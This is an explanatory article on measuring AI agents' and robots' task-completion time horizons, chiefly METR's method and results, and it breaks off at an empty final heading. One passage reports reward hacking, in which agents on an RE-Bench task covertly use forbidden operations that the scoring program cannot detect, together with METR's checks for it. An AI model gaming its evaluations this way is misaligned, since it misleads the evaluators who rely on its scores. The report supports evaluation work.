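# Measuring how long AI agents and household robots can work before failing

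## What it can mean for an agent to work for a long time

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in repeated steps, through software tools or a robot's body, to reach a goal. There is no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the practical definition of an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code.

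Engineers and buyers often describe agents by how long they can work, but "long" can mean several things. One coding agent may finish a job that would take a programmer all day. Another may stay switched on all night, mostly waiting for tests to finish. A household robot may perform sixty actions without help to complete a chore that would take a person three minutes. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani lists at least three things that "long-running" means in practice, including reasoning that has to stay coherent over many dependent steps and a process that merely stays up for hours or days.

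Forecasters want a measure of this kind so they can compare each new model with earlier ones and project the trend into the future. Evaluators want one to judge the risk from AI that acts on its own, since a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to complete a long harmful project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it tends to favour measurements that inform such risk assessments. Users could also draw on the measure to decide which tasks to give an agent and how often to check on it.

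### A coding agent and a household robot

A software agent consists of a model and a scaffold. By itself, the model can do little except take in text and produce text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs its loop of steps. For example, a user might report that a program crashes when saving a file. The scaffold passes the model this report and a list of commands it may request. The model's first output might be a request to run the program. The scaffold runs it and sends back the error message. The model then requests the file that the error points to, writes a correction and requests the tests. Each request and its result make up one step, and the loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to final outcome. METR gives each agent six runs at every task, and on many tasks the same agent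 succeeds in some runs and fails in others.

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports new tests, in commercial scaffolds, of two models that METR had already tested in its default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and GPT-5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Any statement about how long "Opus 4.5" can work is therefore incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

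In a robot, the corresponding program is a robot policy, a learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a policy with three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and an instruction, such as to walk to the dishwasher and open it. The middle layer takes in camera images, fingertip pressure and joint positions, and sets a target position for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer corrects for balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The loop has the same structure as the coding agent's, but the robot's surroundings keep changing while the program computes, and no command can undo physical damage such as a broken plate.

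Clearing a table into a dishwasher is a typical long task for such a policy. *ACT-1* (2025), from the Californian robotics company Sunday, describes a wheeled robot named Memo that picks up wine glasses, plates and metal cutlery, dumps the food waste, loads the dishwasher and runs it. Sunday counts 68 interactions (33 of them distinct) with 21 objects, over more than 130 feet of travel.

### Human time, clock time, step count and time between failures

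**Human time** is how long a skilled person needs for a task, regardless of how fast the agent works. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI agents, is the human time of tasks at which an agent succeeds about half the time. The person is skilled but new to the project, more like a newly hired contractor than someone who wrote the code. Human time can also describe what people ask agents to do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure covers such requests whether or not Codex completed them.

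**Clock time** is how long the agent runs. It depends on the program as much as on the task. *La-JEPA* (2026), a robotics paper, compared policies on one dish-handling task. Successful runs averaged 39 seconds under one policy, while another policy's only success took 269 seconds. Clock time also includes waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed every second of a night in which Claude Code agents built features for a phone app. The agents ran for 14.6 hours, and the model was working for 26% of that time. The rest included builds, tests and idle waiting.

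**Step count** is the number of actions or skills that a task requires. Sunday's table-clearing has a step count of 68, and Figure's robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions. These numbers probably aren't comparable, because each company decides for itself where one action ends and the next begins. Coding agents raise the same difficulty, since reading one file and running a whole test suite may each count as a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Novices' instructions typically set off about five actions and experts' about twelve, so the count reflects the user as well as the work.

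**Time between failures or interventions** is how long an agent goes before something breaks or a person has to step in. Measuring it takes many runs or many hours, whereas a single run can establish, or at least illustrate, the other three quantities. Figure's dishwasher video shows four minutes without human help, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts it made. Sunday has offered slightly more evidence. Its co-founder Tony Zhao told followers that Memo broke no wine glasses in more than 20 live demonstrations, Euronews (2025) reported. That record is short and covers only one kind of failure. A robot that broke a glass in one session out of seven, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 sessions without breaking any.

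Interventions also need careful interpretation, because people step in for reasons other than failure. When Anthropic sorted the reasons users interrupt Claude Code, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 7% of cases, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves.

Two jobs that each take a machine twenty minutes can differ by a factor of thirty in how long they take a person. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At six times human speed, an agent finishes a two-hour debugging task in twenty minutes. Robots are mostly slower than people, by a factor of three to ten according to *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's 2026 review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI. At a fifth of human speed, a robot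 takes twenty minutes to do a chore that takes a person four.

Robots vary a good deal around that number. Rivière and Denain estimate that Figure's robot is only about 40% slower than a person at its dishwasher work, and that Sunday's robot is at least four times slower. If the 40% applies to Figure's four-minute run, a person would take a little under three minutes to do the same chore.

An agent that runs for longer by the clock is therefore not necessarily better. METR attributes much of its agents' speed to taking fewer actions than a programmer would. They often write in a single attempt what a programmer would write and rewrite, and they need to look up less. A better model may therefore have a longer time horizon but finish its runs sooner and in fewer steps.

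Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. Rivière and Denain argue that speed matters little for a household robot, because one that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. It would be worth much less if the owner had to come home every ten minutes to free it from a chair leg. For that buyer, the figure to ask for is the time between interventions, which demonstration videos leave out.

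### Why 1,000 one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task

If an agent solves 1,000 separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A thousand people could each solve one problem within the hour without seeing the others' work. METR treats a search for scattered facts in a 10-million-word text the same way. It intends its tasks to be coherent units that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. The standard example of such a task is again debugging, this time of a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

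The rule exists because an error does more damage when later work depends on it. A wrong answer to the twelfth problem in the batch doesn't affect the thirteenth, but a wrong diagnosis in the first hour of the debugging job can waste the next four hours. A batch shows that an agent can keep going, which is useful to know, but it doesn't test whether the agent can keep later work consistent with earlier work.

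Rivière and Denain describe a very clear case of the batch in robotics. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with no human intervention and a success rate of 99.4%. That implies about five bad folds, each of which spoiled only one napkin. The robot worked at roughly 60% of human speed, so a person would take about a minute per napkin. The run is good evidence about time between interventions, but it provides almost no evidence about long tasks because each task was so short.

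Blahunka's night of app-building is less clear-cut. The agents built 11 features one after another in 14.6 hours, at about 80 minutes each. All the features went into the same app, so a bad change early on could have damaged later work. But a managing agent started a fresh agent for each feature, so only the manager had to keep track of the work through the whole night.

The rule is hard to apply to household chores. Two people can clear a table together, which suggests that the job can be split, but somebody has to open the dishwasher before anything goes in, and the last plates have to fit around the first. Sunday's count of 68 interactions does not show how many depended on earlier ones, and that information would be needed to set a time horizon for chores.

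### How long people leave coding agents running

The most detailed public study of clock time in everyday use is Anthropic's, from February 2026. It measures turns, where a turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, for which Anthropic offers two likely reasons. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

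The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reads this as a sign that better models were not the whole cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. Other figures in the study fit that reading. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, apparently because they were watching for trouble instead of approving each action. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

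Anthropic concludes from this that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its case is a contrast between METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours and the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the warning seems to deserve more weight than the contrast. An agent working at six times human speed would finish a five-hour human task in 50 minutes, so the gap could come almost entirely from comparing the time a person needs with the time an agent takes. Turns that long are still very rare, though that may only mean that most requests are small.

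Turn length can also understate how long an agent works on a hard task. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and every question ends a turn. So a job that takes all afternoon may appear in the data as a dozen short turns. The data cover only interactive sessions, so they omit jobs that people start in the background and leave alone.

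A few months later, OpenAI's researchers used a different unit and got much larger numbers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up all the time that each user's Codex agents were active in a day, including pauses of up to 30 minutes. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. The total can exceed 24 hours because the method adds overlapping turns together. It doesn't measure the length of any single task, since 71 hours could consist entirely of ten-minute jobs.

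OpenAI's staff are also far from typical users. They can use Codex without limits, and nearly 29% of them had five or more agents running at once at some point during the study week. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never had two running at once.

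## How a time horizon is computed

METR computes a time horizon by giving the same tasks to people and to an AI agent. The people's times measure the length of each task, and the agent's successes and failures show how long a task it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks and corrected an error in the statistics, but the basic method is the same.

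### The tasks

The 2025 suite contains 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven machine learning research problems, each with a human time of eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks are Software Atomic Actions, single programming steps that take between one and 30 seconds.

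One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files, and the file names (run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md) give the answer. Another task takes a person 56 minutes and involves writing a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The conversion rules aren't stated, so the solver has to infer them from example files. In an eight-hour task, the solver gets a program that tests trades on past data and has to make it run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking anything the program already does.

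METR wrote the very short tasks to measure old models. GPT-3 scores zero on everything in HCAST and RE-Bench, so those collections cannot be used to measure progress before about 2023. METR wrote 71 of the short tasks without running any model on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. HCAST has few tasks shorter than about four minutes, so METR cannot measure horizons between 30 seconds and four minutes very well.

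An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. The solver works through a command line and needs little knowledge of any particular project. Almost nothing in the environment changes unless the solver changes it, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. A time horizon therefore measures performance on tidy, self-contained computer work. METR expects the figure to vary greatly in other fields.

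### Timing the baseliners

A baseliner is a person METR pays to do a task so that it can measure how long the task takes a human. Most are contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to check for cheating. METR pays bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners. On HCAST, it discards any attempt in which the person used forbidden AI tools.

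Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded.

METR sets a task's human time at the geometric mean of the durations of people's successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* durations. If three people needed 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. The geometric mean suits these data because taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. It also predicts the agents' success better than the ordinary average does.

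Leaving out the failures is harder to defend, though METR has reasons. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the field. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. They regard the 1.5-hour figure as artificially low.

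If the people who would have taken longest give up, the times of those who finish underestimate how long the task takes. The problem is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR used different procedures for the other two collections. On RE-Bench, each baseliner had eight hours to get the best possible score. METR therefore assigns every task a human time of eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, so the pass marks may be somewhat high. For the very short tasks, METR's own staff used a web application that timed them from the end of the general instructions until they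 answered. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much when a task takes two seconds.

METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, about one in eight of the suite, so it estimated their lengths from how long staff had taken while checking them and from similar tasks with measured times. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that 80% of single attempts by baseliners fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at four hours could easily have a true length of two or eight hours.

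### Running the agents

METR first uses a small set of practice tasks, which don't count toward the final score, to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a badly formatted tool request. The basic scaffold in the 2025 work has the model write one command at each step. For OpenAI's o1, METR used a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, the model drafts a plan, proposes three commands based on the plan and three that aren't, and then scores all six twice. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average score.

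The agent then attempts each task six times, starting fresh on each run. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. A run ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. METR checks afterwards that the token limit was high enough, because an agent that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more.

A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target that METR gave the baseliners. Partial work earns no credit. When Kwa and colleagues kept the partial scores, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They think this figure is too high, because an agent can average half marks more easily than it can match a person half the time.

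Automatic scoring also allows reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. One RE-Bench task is to build a language model without certain mathematical operations, including division. Agents sometimes use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to score again. The whole evaluation typically takes one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and METR has to restart runs.

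### The success curve

At this point METR has a human time and a success rate for every task. It fits a curve, the success curve, that gives the agent's probability of success for each human time:

logit *p*(*t*) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the human time of a task and *p*(*t*) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at it. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and it rises as success becomes more likely. For each agent, METR has to find *h*, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β*, the steepness of the curve. The logarithms of time have base 2, so the logit falls by *β* each time the human time doubles.

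The 50% horizon comes straight out of the formula. At *p* = 0.5 the odds are 1 and the logit is 0, so *t* must equal *h*. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for *t* gives

*t*₈₀ = *h* × 2^(−1.39/*β*)

The shallower the curve, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes its values of *β* about 1.44 times as large as those here but changes nothing else.

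To find *h* and *β*, METR looks for the pair of values that would make the observed results most probable. In practice it maximises this sum over all tasks:

Σ *w* [*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)]

*S* is the agent's observed success rate on a task, *p* is the rate the curve predicts, and *w* is the task's weight. The sum is highest when the predictions are close to the results, and drops sharply when the curve assigns a probability near 1 to an outcome that didn't happen.

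METR weights tasks so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the horizon estimate. For example, HCAST has a family of crossword tasks that differ mainly in puzzle size, and an agent that can build one crossword can probably build others. METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping the weights would change the horizons by less than 10%.

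The approach resembles the theory behind standardised tests, where statisticians estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, from the time humans take to do it, so an agent's horizon doesn't depend on how other agents did. This assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30.

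### GPT-5 as a worked example

On the original suite, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. The ratio of 137 to 25 is 5.48, which is about 2.45 doublings. As task length increases from 25 to 137 minutes, the logit of the success probability falls from 1.39 to 0, so *β* is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57.

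A 30-minute task is log₂(137/30), or 2.19, doublings below the 50% horizon. Multiplying by *β* gives a logit of 1.24, which is odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a predicted success rate of 78%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings above the horizon, so its logit is −1.02 and its predicted success rate is 26%.

| Human time of the task | Doublings below (+) or above (−) the 50% horizon | Logit | Predicted success |
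|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | +2.45 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | +2.19 | 1.24 | 78% |
| 1 hour | +1.19 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.81 | −0.46 | 39% |
| 8 hours | −1.81 | −1.02 | 26% |

The curve is shallow. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%, so GPT-5 has a fair chance of completing tasks much longer than its horizon and an appreciable risk of failing at much shorter ones. Someone who needs 95% reliability would have to limit it to tasks shorter than about four minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but this estimate is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

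When a model has a predicted success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks, its chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of them, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks suit the model. If an agent has just failed at a two-hour task, a second try at the same task has less than an even chance of success.

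### Confidence intervals

METR measures the uncertainty of a horizon with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the whole experiment by resampling the existing data. A computer draws task families at random from the suite until it has as many as the suite contains, so it may draw some families more than once and miss others. It draws tasks within each of these families, and runs within each task, in the same way. It then fits the curve to the resampled data and calculates the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this procedure 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

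The computer draws whole families first because an agent tends to succeed or fail at the tasks in a family together. If the computer drew all the tasks independently, 16 crosswords would count as 16 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

For GPT-5 on the original suite, the interval runs from 68 to 281 minutes, or from about half the estimate to about twice it. It is that wide mainly because the suite has few tasks of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that only 14 tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the best models of 2025.

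A few tasks had a large effect on the measured horizon of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR recomputed the horizon without the 34 tasks that it has made public, it fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Removing four RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 passed them in nearly every run, while its predecessor had passed them half the time or less. A developer could have trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign of memorised answers. METR attributes the change to the small number of tasks.

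An unusually easy set of tasks raises the horizons of all models together, so the intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any single horizon. On the other hand, the intervals leave out possible errors in the human times and in the assumed shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limitations, one of its main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

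### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with a larger one called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, for a total of 228. The new suite has 157 tasks from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 very short tasks as the original. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing each one's definition, human time or both. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

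The main purpose was to add long tasks, since the best models were already passing most of the old ones. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Only five of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, however, so the top of the scale consists mostly of estimates. METR suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than listed. If many estimates are off by large factors, the highest ones will tend to be too high. METR roughly calculates that such errors may inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and that the true figures could be about 30% lower. Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the two might roughly cancel for the strongest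 models.

At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better under Vivaria, and most of the other differences were small. It also ran three models on the new tasks under both systems, and their time horizons barely differed.

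The new tasks changed the measured horizons, although the models were the same. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes in METR's comparison to 214, with an interval from 117 to 480. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new horizons lie within the old intervals, so the changes are no larger than the method's stated uncertainty would suggest, but they show why a horizon should be reported with the name of its task suite. If GPT-5's old horizon were compared with a newer model's result on Time Horizon 1.1, the effect of the new tasks would be mistaken for progress by the newer model. The update also made the measured growth since 2023 look faster, because the horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models mostly rose.

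### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software scored values of *h* and *β* by how well they matched the results, but it also subtracted a penalty equal to the square of *β*, a technique known as regularisation. Statisticians use such penalties to stop a model from fitting random quirks in a small data set. Here the penalty made every curve a little too shallow by favouring small values of *β*, and there was no good reason to prefer shallow curves.

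How much this matters depends on where the agent's results lie. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where it starts to fail. With a *β* of 0.8, the curve falls to 50% at about 6.7 hours. With a *β* of 0.7, the curve is slightly shallower. It passes through the same 90% point but doesn't reach 50% until about 8.8 hours, which makes the horizon about two hours longer for the same performance.

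A shallower curve tends to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models, which find most of the suite easy, and to shorten those of weak models, which fail at most of the tasks. The 80% horizons came out too low for all models.

METR made the penalty negligible. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, those of earlier models changed less, and the 80% horizons generally rose. Both GPT-5 figures in the worked example predate the correction, so the true curve is probably somewhat steeper than a *β* of 0.57 implies. A 20% change is small compared with intervals that span a factor of two in each direction, but the correction most affected the strongest models, which get the most attention.

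Failures on very easy tasks can still make a curve too shallow. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, but agents occasionally fail them. Each such failure makes the fit much worse, and the software can compensate only by flattening the whole curve. METR tested the effect by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. For a model this strong, the 50% horizon depends partly on failures on tasks that a person finishes in seconds or minutes.

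The lasting fix for the far end of the curve is to add more long tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1, which contains no task longer than 30 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite.

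## Measured horizons of software agents

The oldest model in METR's series is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its 50% time horizon is about two seconds, less time than a person needs to pick out the shell script from four file names. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released seven years later, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Between the two models, the horizon doubled a little over 14 times, or roughly once every six months.

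### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
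| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR (2026) published the figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 in January with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. They predate the March correction, which shortened recent horizons, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably larger than it looks here. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

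Progress was uneven. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, but its horizon was only slightly longer, and the two models' confidence intervals largely overlap. The longest horizon then rose about twelvefold in the nine months between the releases of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about twelvefold again in the following year.

All these horizons are for a 50% success rate. For Opus 4.6, raising the required rate to 80% cuts the horizon from 12 hours to just over one hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do some tasks that take experts hours, but was reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. METR thought this helped to explain why models that beat people on many benchmarks were still not dependably useful in everyday work.

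The series also has gaps because METR has limited staff time, gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, and publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. Some models may therefore already have longer horizons than any METR has published.

### How fast the horizon doubles

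METR has published several doubling times, and they differ mainly because they cover different years.

| Published | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | original suite | about 7 months | – |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1, with original-suite results for the oldest models | 196 days (6.5 months) | – |
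| January 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
| January 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| November 2026 | recent models | Time Horizon 2 | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months |

The long-run figure of January 2026 combines old and new measurements. Running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks would have required substantial changes to the scaffold, so METR reused their old horizons. The figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024 don't include these three models, but they are based on fewer models overall. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original suite, and only 11 of those 14 were the best available when they came out.

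These differences in doubling time greatly affect forecasts. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year. The factor is about seven if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and about 17 if it doubles every 2.9 months.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, it is 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on Time Horizon 1.1. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or 3.6 months. The November estimate is the same, so it gives little sign that progress has slowed or sped up since 2024, but its interval excludes the long-run doubling time of six and a half to seven months.

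Some press accounts confuse the two rates. Newsroom America reported in November that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The March 2025 estimate was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

Doubling times are more reliable than horizons. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would not change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

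The trend is still hard to extrapolate. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR and writes about AI forecasting, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher in case the faster recent rate continued. Opus 4.6, which appeared in February, closed half the gap between the previous best horizon and the forecast. In early March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December on software tasks like METR's, if horizons that long could still be measured.

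### How the task suite ran out

A suite of tasks can measure an agent's horizon only if the agent fails enough of the longer ones. Five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, and Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what the suite can measure. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

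When only a handful of tasks lie at the top of the scale, METR's confidence interval can extend much further above the central estimate than below it. Some of METR's resamples leave out most of the tasks the agent failed, so the fitted success curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. A resample with extra failures shortens the horizon by less, because the agent's many successes on shorter tasks keep the curve high. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is 66 hours, which is 5.5 times the central estimate and more than twice as long as any task in the suite. The lower end is a little under half the central estimate.

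The choice of curve also starts to matter more. When METR fitted other reasonable curves to the same results, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%. METR also tried treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, in case inflated estimates caused the long horizons. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. This is fairly good evidence that a few badly overestimated tasks did not produce the result. But a horizon longer than any task in the suite is an extrapolation, and more runs on the same tasks would not test it directly.

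METR could give only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, "at least 16 hours". The model's interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely inside that of Opus 4.6. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing them directly is more informative than the overlap suggests, but the task suite could no longer show how large the improvement was.

In June 2026, METR (2026) took a shortcut with Claude Mythos 5, testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on its abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the model to be roughly on trend and thought it probably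 could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A few demanding tasks can show a good deal about how well a model can do AI research, but they cannot place the model on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

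### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

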